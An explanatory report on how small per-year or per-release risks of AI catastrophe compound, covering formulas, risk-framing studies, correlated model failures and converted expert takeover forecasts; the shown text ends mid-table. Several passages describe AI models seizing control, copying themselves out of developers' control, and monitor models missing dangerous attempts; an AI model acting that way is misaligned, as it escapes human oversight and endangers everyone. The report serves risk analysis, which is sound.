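# How small yearly risks of AI catastrophe add up over time

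## How does a small yearly risk become a large one, and why is it easy to miss?

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. This definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who is quoted in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023). A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone lived. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and asteroid impacts have been considered possible causes for longer than advanced artificial intelligence (AI). AI is now included mainly because people could permanently lose control of systems more capable than themselves.

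A probability of catastrophe has to come with a time period, since "a 1% chance" could mean 1% a day or 1% a century. Forecasters and regulators mostly choose short periods, which yield small numbers. For example, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested a limit of 1% existential risk per month for each leading AI company, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds that proposal into an economic model. How large a risk of 1% a month or 1% a year becomes depends on how long it continues, and people are poor at working out the total in their heads. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a century is 63%.

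### Terms and formulas

*Period risk* is the chance that a catastrophe happens in one period (a month, a year, a century), given that it has not happened before. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that it happens at least once over a longer stretch of time. Unlike a flood or a car crash, an existential catastrophe can happen at most once, so its cumulative risk is the chance that it has happened by the end of that stretch.

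Suppose the period risk is r in every year. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − r. Only the futures that survive the first year face the second, and a share 1 − r of those survive it too, which makes the chance of getting through both (1 − r) × (1 − r). After n years the chance of having come through all of them is (1 − r)^n. Cumulative risk is whatever is left over:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)^n

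At 1% a year the chance of survival is 0.99 after one year, 0.904 after ten and 0.366 after a hundred, and 1 − 0.366 gives the 63% above. Thorstad writes the same formula with centuries in place of years. The unit makes no difference as long as r and n share it. If the risk changes from year to year, each year contributes its own factor, with r_t for the risk in year t:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_n)

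Here is what the constant-rate formula gives for three yearly rates.

| Yearly risk | Over 10 years | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Years until the total reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 6,931 |

If the yearly risk is cut tenfold, the total risk takes about ten times as long to reach the same level. A yearly risk of 1% produces a total risk of 9.6% after ten years, while a yearly risk of 0.1% takes a hundred years to reach 9.5%.

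Cutting time into years is a bookkeeping convenience, and for some purposes it helps to do without it. The *hazard rate* is the same conditional chance expressed as a rate at each moment, much as a speedometer shows speed at an instant and leaves the distance to be worked out. Over a very short time dt, a hazard rate h gives a chance of h × dt that the catastrophe happens. The probability of having survived so far, S, therefore shrinks by S × h × dt in each short interval, and a quantity that shrinks in proportion to its own size decays exponentially. Sum the hazard rate over the whole stretch (integrate it, if it varies) and the result is the *cumulative hazard*, H. Then S = e^(−H), and

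cumulative risk = 1 − e^(−H)

In Gan's AI example, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 over a year, so the chance of catastrophe that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Working backward, a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to H = ln 4, or about 1.386. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability and has no upper limit.

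The distinction between hazard and probability matters when the numbers are large. A safety measure that halved the hazard rate at every moment would reduce the cumulative hazard H from 1.386 to 0.693, and the cumulative risk from 75% to 50%. Halving the probability directly would wrongly give 37.5%. The distinction hardly matters when the numbers are small, because a constant hazard of 0.01 a year gives a yearly period risk of 0.995%.

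### When adding is good enough

Most people who add up a repeated risk multiply the yearly figure by the number of years. For a risk of 0.1% a year over ten years, this gives 1%, which is close enough to the exact answer of 0.996%. For 1% a year over a century, it gives 100%, or certain catastrophe, when the right answer is 63.4%. Over two centuries it gives 200%, which is impossible for a probability, and the right answer is 87%.

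Adding yearly risks gives the expected *number* of events, which can be higher than the chance of at least one. For a 1% yearly chance of flood over fifty years, *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) gives a 60% chance of no flood, 31% of one, 8% of two and 1% of three or more. The average is half a flood, or 50 × 1%. But the chance of at least one flood is only 39.5%, because the sum counts a future with two floods twice. When the sum is small, futures with two floods are so rare that the double counting makes little difference.

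The simple sum nr overstates the total risk by roughly half the square of the sum, because 1 − (1 − r)^n expands to nr − n(n − 1)r²/2 plus smaller terms. When the sum is 1%, the error is about 0.005 of a percentage point. At 10% it is about half a point, and at 50% it is more than ten points. Since the error is always an overestimate, the sum is a safe upper bound, but it is a bad estimate once it gets much beyond 10%.

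The shortcut appears in published research on this subject. Fansher, Walls and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative visualizations*, told participants that a Thanksgiving dinner for ten carried a 40% risk of COVID-19 transmission if 4% of the community was infected. That figure is ten times 4%, but if the diners' infections are independent, the chance that at least one diner has the virus is 1 − 0.96^10, or 33.5%.

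Going from a total back to a yearly rate means undoing the power. If C is the cumulative risk over n years and the rate is constant, then

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − C)^(1/n)

Toby Ord, a philosopher whose estimate Thorstad cites, puts existential risk for this century at about one in six. If the risk is the same every year, that is 0.18% a year. A 10% risk over the century works out at 0.105% a year, and a 50% risk at 0.69%. Dividing the total by a hundred gives 0.167%, 0.1% and 0.5%, so this shortcut again understates the yearly risk only slightly when the total is low, but considerably when it is high.

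### What the formula assumes

The risk in one year can depend on what happened in earlier years. A crisis can leave the next year more dangerous, and a near miss can frighten governments into making it safer. The product formula still holds, provided that each r_t is the risk in year t *given survival up to then*. The chance of surviving two years always equals the chance of surviving the first times the chance of surviving the second given survival of the first, and the same step extends to any number of years. If the risk in the first year is 10% and the lessons of that year would cut the next year's risk to 2%, the total risk is 1 − 0.90 × 0.98, or 11.8%, even though the two years are not independent. Independence matters only when someone estimates each year's risk in isolation and then multiplies the survival chances.

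A yearly risk of 1% means a 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before, and much confusion comes from dropping that condition. If the risk stays constant, the chance, as of today, that the catastrophe arrives in the hundredth year is only 0.37%, because humanity has a 37% chance of surviving until that year begins. These unconditional chances add up to 63.4% over the century, since the catastrophe can arrive in only one year. But people alive in the hundredth year would still face a 1% risk that year, so reading 0.37% as their risk would understate it by nearly two thirds.

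The table above assumes that the yearly rate stays constant, but over a century of technological development something will change. If the rate is 1% for ten years and then 0.01% for the remaining ninety, the century's total falls from 63.4% to 10.4%. If it starts at 0.1% and doubles every twenty years, the total is 46%, compared with 9.5% at a constant 0.1%. If the rate keeps falling fast enough, the total never approaches 100%, even over unlimited time. When nobody knows the rate, each safe year is some evidence that it is low, which lowers the estimated total.

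### Russell's tightrope and the Stern Review

The argument became familiar through nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher and anti-nuclear campaigner, is usually credited with remarking that one may expect a tightrope walker to stay up for ten minutes, but it would be foolish to expect him to stay up for two hundred years. Two hundred years contain about 10.5 million ten-minute stretches. Even a walker with only a one-in-a-million chance of falling in each stretch would have a 99.997% chance of falling at some point in that time.

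The image also implies a constant yearly risk, since the man never climbs down and nobody puts up a net. Russell argued in 1957 that nuclear war was close to a statistical certainty, and it has not happened in the sixty-nine years since. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of going that long without a nuclear war would be almost exactly one half. At 5% a year, it would be about 3%. Rates well above 1% therefore look hard to reconcile with history, but 1% does not, and a 1% yearly risk would still make nuclear war close to certain if it lasted long enough.

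The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change that the British government published in 2006, used the same arithmetic to decide how much weight to give future welfare. The Review saw no ethical reason to care less about people because they live later. It gave their welfare less weight only because humanity might not survive that long, and it set the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next hundred years, so welfare a hundred years from now counts for about 90% as much as welfare today.

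In a list of economic parameters, a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction is easy to mistake for a technicality, even though it implies nearly one chance in ten of extinction within a century. That is a startling thing for a government report to assume. Over ten thousand years, the same yearly risk leaves humanity less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving.

### What people make of the same risk in two forms

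Psychologists have studied this gap since the 1970s, when most American motorists knew that seat belts worked but few wore them. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein proposed that drivers were considering the risk of only one trip at a time. They estimated that about 1 car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Odds that low are easy to ignore, and experience teaches drivers to ignore them, because on every safe trip wearing a seat belt is an inconvenience with no benefit.

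This work followed an earlier experiment in which the same researchers had people run an imaginary farm and decide which hazards to insure against. Every hazard carried the same expected loss, about $495, and every policy cost $500. Most players (73%) insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which was enough to lose the farm. Standard economic theory predicts the opposite, since insurance is worth most against a loss people can't absorb. The players seem to have treated a low enough probability as zero.

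If drivers do the same, a longer view ought to change their minds. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. Using the compounding formula, Slovic and colleagues put the chance of dying in a crash over that time at about 1%, and the chance of at least one disabling injury at about 33%, compared with 40% by plain addition. They then recruited 79 people, most of them students, through an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. A random half read the odds for a single trip, and the rest read the lifetime odds for 40,000 trips. In the single-trip group, 10% thought the information would change their use of seat belts, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 54% in the single-trip group and 78% in the lifetime group.

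A serious flaw in the study is that each group also read a short argument alongside the odds. People who saw the single-trip odds read that belts were "just not necessary", while people who saw the lifetime odds read that wearing them was quite important. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the odds and how much from being told what to conclude. Participants also only predicted their own behaviour, and Slovic and colleagues doubted that a change in attitude would last through thousands more uneventful trips.

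In *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication*, Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) later studied flood risk without a sales pitch. In two experiments, people who read about the risk over a longer period, such as 30 years, perceived more danger than people who read about the risk for one year. In a third, participants who had looked at photographs of houses in a flooded region also perceived more risk, although the photographs gave no information about how often floods occur. So a rise in perceived danger does not by itself mean that people understand the odds better.

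### Tests with money at stake

The most thorough evidence comes from six online experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues. Participants received a notional sum, $95 in most versions, and about one in a hundred, drawn by lottery, was paid according to their choices. In the first experiment, 1,076 people chose repeatedly between losing 45 cents for certain and taking a 1% chance of losing $45. Half of them read that the chance of loss was 1% per play. The others read that it was 26% over 30 plays, which is the same risk. The 26% version raised the share choosing the certain loss by 11.7 percentage points, from 58%.

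When the choice was presented as a decision about flood insurance, with yearly and 30-year odds, the effect was 15.2 points. It was 12.5 points when gains and losses carried over from round to round. Among people who lived in flood-prone American counties, it fell to 5.7 points, perhaps because 72% of them already bought the insurance when shown the yearly figure.

The effect mostly lasted over 15 rounds, even though participants learned after each round whether a loss had occurred. Slovic and colleagues had feared that such experience would wear it away for seat belts. In the flood-prone sample, the effect did disappear in the round just after a flood.

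Lengthening the period further had surprisingly little effect. In the fifth experiment, the researchers gave the odds over 5, 10, 30 or 200 years, which raised the stated probability from 5% for the shortest period to 87% for the longest. Insurance purchases were 14 to 17 points higher than in the one-year version for all four periods, with no reliable difference among them. The sixth experiment, which varied the probability and the period separately, helps to explain why. Each extra percentage point of stated risk raised purchases by 0.4 points when the period was 10 years, but by only 0.2 points when it was 200. This difference came mostly from stated risks above 50%, where people evidently noticed that an 87% risk over 200 years is less serious than an 87% risk over 10, and bought less insurance against it. Below 50%, the length of the period made little difference to purchases.

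Some participants who had read the 5-year odds still made a mistake. After five rounds without a flood, they dropped their insurance in the sixth, as if the danger had expired. The risk in year six was still 1%, even after five years without a flood.

Other studies ask people to estimate the total risk themselves. On average people guess too low, but some guess too high. In an online survey about floods, *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, by De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues, found that one group severely underestimated the cumulative risk and another moderately overestimated it. The underestimators also made riskier choices. Guesses also vary when risk builds up over people instead of years. *Communicating COVID-19 exposure risk with an interactive website counteracts risk misestimation* (2023) asked website visitors to guess the chance of meeting someone with COVID-19 at events of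 various sizes. The average guess was only 2.5 points too low, but there were large errors in both directions.

Giving people the right total may not be enough, because some won't believe it. Fansher and colleagues note that an accumulated risk can look implausible beside the small risk it was calculated from, which makes readers distrust the data. In a follow-up study, they found that a step-by-step graphic showing where the total comes from increased trust by making people feel they understood it.

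### Which version is the right one?

These experiments show that people's willingness to accept a risk depends on how it is framed. People buy more insurance when a risk is presented as 26% over 30 years than when it is presented as 1% a year, although the two figures describe the same risk. The experiments do not show which response is better. In the first experiment by Chaudhry and colleagues, the certain loss of 45 cents equalled the expected loss from the gamble, so a person who cared only about averages could reasonably have chosen either. When they later raised the price of insurance to almost three times the expected loss, the 30-year odds still increased purchases by about as much as before.

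De La Maza and colleagues argue that yearly figures could expose the public to harm that people "would not accept when fully informed". This assumes that the choice people make after seeing the total is the informed one, which is the point in dispute. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this assumption more directly by showing some participants both the yearly and the 30-year odds. Averaged over all rounds, this group bought insurance 3 points more often than people who saw only the yearly odds, and 2.2 points less often than people who saw only the 30-year odds. They conclude that seeing the long-term odds partly skews choices and partly informs them, which seems fair, though differences this small are weak evidence for a general rule. Participants in these studies were also deciding about car crashes, floods and small sums of money, not a danger to humanity as a whole.

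Either framing can mislead if someone picks the period to suit the conclusion. A 1% yearly risk seems negligible when stated as about one in 36,000 per day, while a 0.01% yearly risk seems alarming when stated as more than 99% over fifty thousand years. A sensible period is one that fits the decision at hand. Someone taking out a 30-year mortgage has reason to consider the risk of flooding over 30 years, because they will own the house for roughly that long. Slovic and colleagues saw that motorists and safety officials could disagree about seat belts, each "with some justice", since the motorist was thinking about one trip and the official about a whole population's driving.

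Thorstad raises a related objection to Bostrom's argument that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth more than a hundred million lives, given how many people could live on Earth in the next billion years. The reduction Bostrom describes is in cumulative risk over that billion years. For humanity to have even a millionth of a percentage point chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million, so a tiny reduction in cumulative risk requires an enormous reduction in the risk in every century. Thorstad adds that people alive today have little control over the risk a thousand centuries from now, and concludes that it is more honest to discuss the risk per period.

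The point about control is a good one over a billion years, but it is much weaker over thirty or fifty. Over a few decades, many of the same governments and companies, and often the same people, repeatedly decide whether to take the risk, and they are responsible for the combined effect of those decisions.

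## What repeats in AI development: years, models or companies?

AI risk comes from companies' decisions to train a stronger model, release it and keep running it for millions of customers, and each company makes these decisions on its own schedule rather than once a year. Compounding a risk requires a unit that repeats, which for AI could be a period of time, a model generation, a company or a single use of a model. A risk of 0.5% gives very different totals for different units, because the unit determines how often the risk repeats. The monthly limit that the AI Futures Project suggested applies to each company separately, so the total also depends on the number of companies.

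### State hazard and step hazard

Bostrom drew a distinction that helps here in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more capable than people. A *state hazard* is danger that accrues for as long as a given technology exists or is in use. A *step hazard* is danger that comes from moving to a more capable technology, however long the move takes. (Bostrom's own terms were "state risk" and "step risk".)

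Natural dangers such as asteroids, the example in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, are also state hazards. A collision by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is one more year in which it could happen. The usual example of a step hazard is the creation of the first superintelligence, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats as a spike in risk around a single event.

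Today's AI development plausibly involves both state and step hazards, and Gan gives an example of each. Keeping a model in use is a state hazard, because the model can act against its developers' intentions and has more chances to do so the longer it stays in use. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step hazard.

A yearly rate suits a risk that adds up over time. If running today's models carries a risk of 0.1% a year, running them for two years carries about 0.2%. But suppose that building their successor carries a risk of 0.5%, whether the work takes six months or three years. The yearly rate would be about 1% in the first case and 0.17% in the second, even though the total risk is the same, so it makes more sense to quote this risk per generation.

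*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a fuller account of a state hazard from AI. It describes a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something triggers it. The trigger could be misalignment, meaning that a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary malfunction, so solving misalignment would not end the danger. Stix and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a society in this state would never face a loss of control.

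The argument includes no probabilities and depends on the hazard staying above some minimum. If engineers kept making malfunctions rarer, the cumulative risk could level off well below 100%. People might also be able to contain the eventual failure, since "loss of control" here ranges from damaging but recoverable events to extinction.

### Sixty releases

For a step hazard, suppose three companies each release four models a year, and every release carries an illustrative 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe. In five years the companies make 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 releases, and the cumulative risk is 1 − 0.995^60, or 26%. The table shows how the cumulative risk changes when the companies change their pace but keep the same risk per release.

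| Releases per company per year | Releases in five years | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 60 | 5.8% | 26.0% |
| 8 | 120 | 11.3% | 45.2% |

If every company released models twice as often, the yearly risk would nearly double, even though each company could truthfully report that its models were no more dangerous than before. Three more companies releasing four models a year would have the same effect, and in both cases no single company's safety report would show the increase.

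Four releases a year is slow by current standards. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了*, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between the start of 2026 and 22 September. Ten Chinese developers released at least 28 more. That makes at least 42 in 265 days, or about 58 a year. If each release carried a 0.5% risk, a year at that pace would carry a 25% risk, almost as much as five years in the example.

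Hardly anyone would accept that number, because most of these releases are not steps in Bostrom's sense. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and followed it 19 days later with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, at half the price. On 9 November, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) reported the launch of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came about ten weeks after version 5.1. A model that matches what a competitor already sells may bring hardly any new danger of this kind, although it does add to the number of systems in use.

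Gan makes step hazard depend on how much frontier capability grows, rather than on the number of releases. On this view, if one large advance carries a 2% risk, splitting it into four smaller releases gives each about 0.5% and leaves the total at 2%. Doubling the number of releases then doubles the yearly hazard only if capability also grows twice as fast. The table applies instead to dangers that come with every launch regardless of its size, such as a botched safety test or a new bug in the system that monitors the model.

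*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* goes to the other extreme and says that step risks do not accumulate over time, because there is only one risky event. If only the first superintelligence matters, earlier releases don't count as separate risks, and compounding 0.5% sixty times is the wrong calculation. This seems too simple for an industry with several competitors. Unless the first company to succeed stops the others, the second and third will take the same step, possibly with less care.

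### Each use as a separate risk

The smallest unit that repeats is a single request to a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies how failures too rare to show up in testing appear once enough people use a model. Developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of requests, while customers send billions a day. If a failure has a one-in-a-billion chance per request, a test of a thousand requests will almost certainly miss it, but it has a 63% chance of happening at least once on any day with a billion requests.

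Some real requests are riskier than others, so Jones and colleagues give each request its own *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. The formula for changing yearly risks then gives the chance of at least one failure, with requests in place of years.

A few requests with unusually high probabilities of getting a harmful answer often account for most of the total risk. Jones and colleagues estimate how high these probabilities will be in a sample larger than any tested. They convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p), and look at the ten highest scores in the test set. Near the top of the range, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises, so they extend that line to rarer, more dangerous requests. In trials with requests for dangerous chemical and biological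 information, they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

Risk compounds straightforwardly across a model's answers, because the software draws each answer at random and one draw does not affect the next. But these failures are far less serious than an existential catastrophe. Even if a model explained how to make chlorine gas a thousand times, it would not threaten civilisation. Counting individual uses would matter to existential risk only if some of them could end in catastrophe, such as a request that helps someone build a pandemic virus, or a task in which a model has the chance to copy itself out of its developer's control.

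Customers also change models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports, using data from the hosting company Vercel, that models have a half-life of six weeks in use and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. The world is therefore exposed to each model only briefly, but it is always exposed to some recent model. For a state hazard, it makes sense to add up the whole period during which such systems are running, whichever version is in use.

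### When one flaw decides every case

The 26% in the release example is correct if each release carries a 0.5% risk given that all the earlier ones went safely. In practice, assessors judge one model at a time from its own test results, so sixty estimates of 0.5% do not necessarily compound to 26%.

Suppose that all three companies use the same training method, and that there is a 0.5% chance that this method produces models that seize control as soon as they can. An assessor looking at any one of the sixty releases on its own would rightly put its risk at 0.5%. But after the first release, we would know whether the method is safe. If nothing happens, the other 59 releases add no risk, so the total risk is also 0.5%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The textbook case is a power station whose backup generators are all in the same basement, where one flood can disable them all.

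Without knowing how the failures are related, one can still put limits on the total. Let p_i be the chance that release i would cause a catastrophe, judged on its own. Then

largest p_i ≤ cumulative risk ≤ p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n

The total risk is at least the risk from the most dangerous release, because a catastrophe from that release counts toward the total. It is at most the sum of the risks from all the releases, because the sum counts an outcome once for each release that fails in it. For sixty releases that each carry a 0.5% risk, the total is between 0.5% and 30%.

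The total can range sixtyfold, from 0.5% to 30%, and the independent case, at 26%, is close to the top. Reaching 30% would require sixty flaws, no two of which could ever occur together, and that is hard to imagine. Shared causes greatly reduce the total only if they account for nearly all of the risk. If half of each release's 0.5% risk comes from one flaw shared by all the releases and half from flaws of its own, the total is 14%. If nine tenths is shared, the total is 3.4%, still about seven times the risk of a single release.

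### Do different models fail in the same way?

Different companies' models are likely to share flaws. The leading companies train similar neural networks on much of the same internet text and adjust them with human feedback. Some developers also train models on the output of other models. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers trained Alpaca on examples generated by an OpenAI model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses the "component sharing hypothesis", the idea that systems built on the same model or the same data tend to fail the same people.

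*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 350 models make the same mistakes. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of 14,042 questions, compared with 33% if they had been guessing. On another set, with more possible answers per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often. Surprisingly, accurate models made more similar mistakes than weak ones, even when different companies had built them.

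Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about events whose outcomes were later known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some of the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, which complicates the comparison. Any forecasters, human or machine, will also tend to miss the same surprising events.

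In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) turned that last worry into a general objection. Two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. When Jo and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement between models shrank, and some of it became slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed only OpenAI models, which presumably have a lot in common, the agreement could no longer be distinguished from noise, because questions that were hard for OpenAI models were counted as hard in general. The agreement reappeared as they added models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show whether models agree because they are alike or because the questions are hard.

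This dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for estimating the total risk. If sixty releases would either all fail or all be safe, the total is low whether the cause is shared training data or a problem that defeats every model. But more varied training methods would help in the first case and might do little in the second. The larger limitation is that all these studies count wrong answers. Nobody has measured whether models would share the rare failures that could lead to a catastrophe, and picking the same wrong option in an exam is weak evidence that they would.

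Shared flaws are also less reassuring than the bounds suggest. They reduce the chance that at least one of many releases fails, but increase the chance that several safeguards fail together. Suppose a model attempts something dangerous in 1% of cases, and a second model that monitors it would miss a dangerous attempt in 1% of cases. If the two fail independently, a dangerous attempt gets through in 0.01% of cases. If they fail in the same cases, that could rise to as much as 1%. Kim and colleagues found a mild version of this when they used models to grade other models. The graders marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake. So if companies rely on AI to check AI, correlated errors may make each release riskier, while lowering the total risk for a given risk per release.

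### What is new in each generation

A shared flaw can be dropped from the calculation after the first safe release only if that release would have exposed it. If a training method produces models that would seize control given the ability, the safe release of a model without that ability is not evidence that the flaw is absent. The flaw could persist through dozens of harmless generations and cause a catastrophe in the first one capable of acting on it.

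Capabilities sometimes arrive suddenly. *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, as incremental improvements that crossed "an invisible line". Coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, had existed for months but often made mistakes. These two models made them dependable enough for daily work. *AI's biggest launch week and the fight over the brakes* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for its cyberattack abilities. The safe record of its predecessors is little evidence that Astra is safe in this respect, because none of them had the same abilities.

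Automated AI research has advanced just as fast. 新智元 cites a report in which Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude could lead on its own. The estimate was under 1% in February 2026, 12% in May, 22% in July and 26% in August. Even if the February model had been judged safe, that would have been little evidence of what the August model might do with so much more responsibility.

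All this makes a constant risk of 0.5% per release implausible. More likely, most releases add very little risk and a few add a lot. Suppose that 54 of the sixty releases carry a 0.05% risk each, and the six that bring important new abilities carry 4.5% each. The average is still about 0.5%, and if the failures are independent, the total is still 26%. If the releases share a flaw and tend to fail together, the total could be lower, but not lower than the risk of the worst release, which is now 4.5% instead of 0.5%. A company or regulator with limited time would do better to spend it on those six releases than to divide it equally among all sixty.

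### Harms that build up to a collapse

So far, this report has assumed that a catastrophe either happens or does not, and that a safe year leaves the world no worse than before. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another way danger can grow over time. The paper distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, an abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligence, from *accumulative* existential risk, in which a series of smaller harms occurs, each survivable, and wears down society until another shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

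Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040, about a blackout that a healthier society might have survived. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another drift into war.

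One objection is that civilisations have often collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks travel quickly, but it only partly supports the reply, because the world recovered and an existential catastrophe requires permanent damage. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, with separate bodies watching different sectors and sharing data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

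Kasirzadeh's account differs from compounding. Compounding combines the yearly chances of a single event that may never happen, whereas in Kasirzadeh's account actual damage accumulates and raises the risk in each later year (r_t in the formula). If the risk starts at 0.1% and each year's damage adds another 0.1 percentage points, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is 5.4%, compared with 1.0% at a constant 0.1%. A year without a catastrophe also means something different. In the release example it might be a sign that the methods are sound, but in Kasirzadeh's story the world became fragile during the years before the blackout.

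Other writers use the label more loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) includes enfeeblement, in which people gradually lose the ability to manage without AI, as well as the concentration of power and the permanent lock-in of one set of values. Values could become locked in gradually, without any collapse or triggering shock, so there might be no single year in which the catastrophe happened. The formulas for cumulative risk need a year, so someone would have to choose one.

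## What can be said when nobody knows the yearly rate?

Nobody can measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past catastrophes to count. The rates in the examples so far were illustrations. People who work on AI publish forecasts, but these cover periods from one year to the rest of the century, and some hold only under conditions that headlines leave out. Converting them to yearly rates makes them easier to compare.

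### Converting current forecasts

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. A constant 4% a year would give only 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the risk would have to average about 5.9% a year in the second and third years, so Christiano expected the danger to grow somewhat. Christiano adds that the numbers don't come from a model capable of "precise or stable estimates."

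By November the estimates were higher. In the Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto that month, Christiano called an AI takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). A week later, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (transcript in Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

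EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) compares Christiano's November figures of 10% for one year and 50% for three. As the article notes, the 10% is an overall estimate, while the 50% applies only if developers go as fast as they can. The figures therefore don't require the yearly risk to rise. Christiano told Patel that the one-year risk in the full-speed case would be "significantly more" than 10%, and a constant 20.6% a year fits that description and gives 50% over three years. The yearly risk would seem to more than double only if the 10% also applied at full speed. A constant 10% gives 27% over three years, so reaching 50% would take a risk of about 25% in each of the second and third years. Christiano also said in Toronto that "much of the risk is further out", but this doesn't require a rising rate either, because at a constant 20.6% nearly 60% of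 the three-year risk falls after the first year.

It is also unclear how far Christiano's one-year estimate moved between September and November. "More like 10% than 1%" is an answer about orders of magnitude. The halfway point between 1% and 10% is 3.2% in terms of ratios, so the 4% from September would already count as more like 10%. Christiano had certainly become more worried. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, mentions one reason, the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The "about 10%" in that title is firmer than what Christiano said.

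Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*, quoted Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, as seeing a "maybe 20%" chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave the reader dead, enslaved or caught up in collateral damage such as a major war. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, then wrongly attributed this estimate to Christiano and shortened the period for the coin flip from three years to "the next year or so". Readers of that article would infer a one-year risk of about 50% in the full-speed case, more than twice what the lecture implied. According to Dellinger, Christiano does not expect companies to build as fast as they can.

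Some forecasts cover longer periods. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years, but warned that such numbers are "all just gut feelings". Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, put the chance of some form of AI takeover by 2040 at 35–40%, according to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026). EconoTimes also reported that the AI researcher Alex Turner estimated a one in three chance that AI kills humanity within ten years.

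| Forecaster | Forecast | Same risk as a constant yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% in 3 years | 5.3% |
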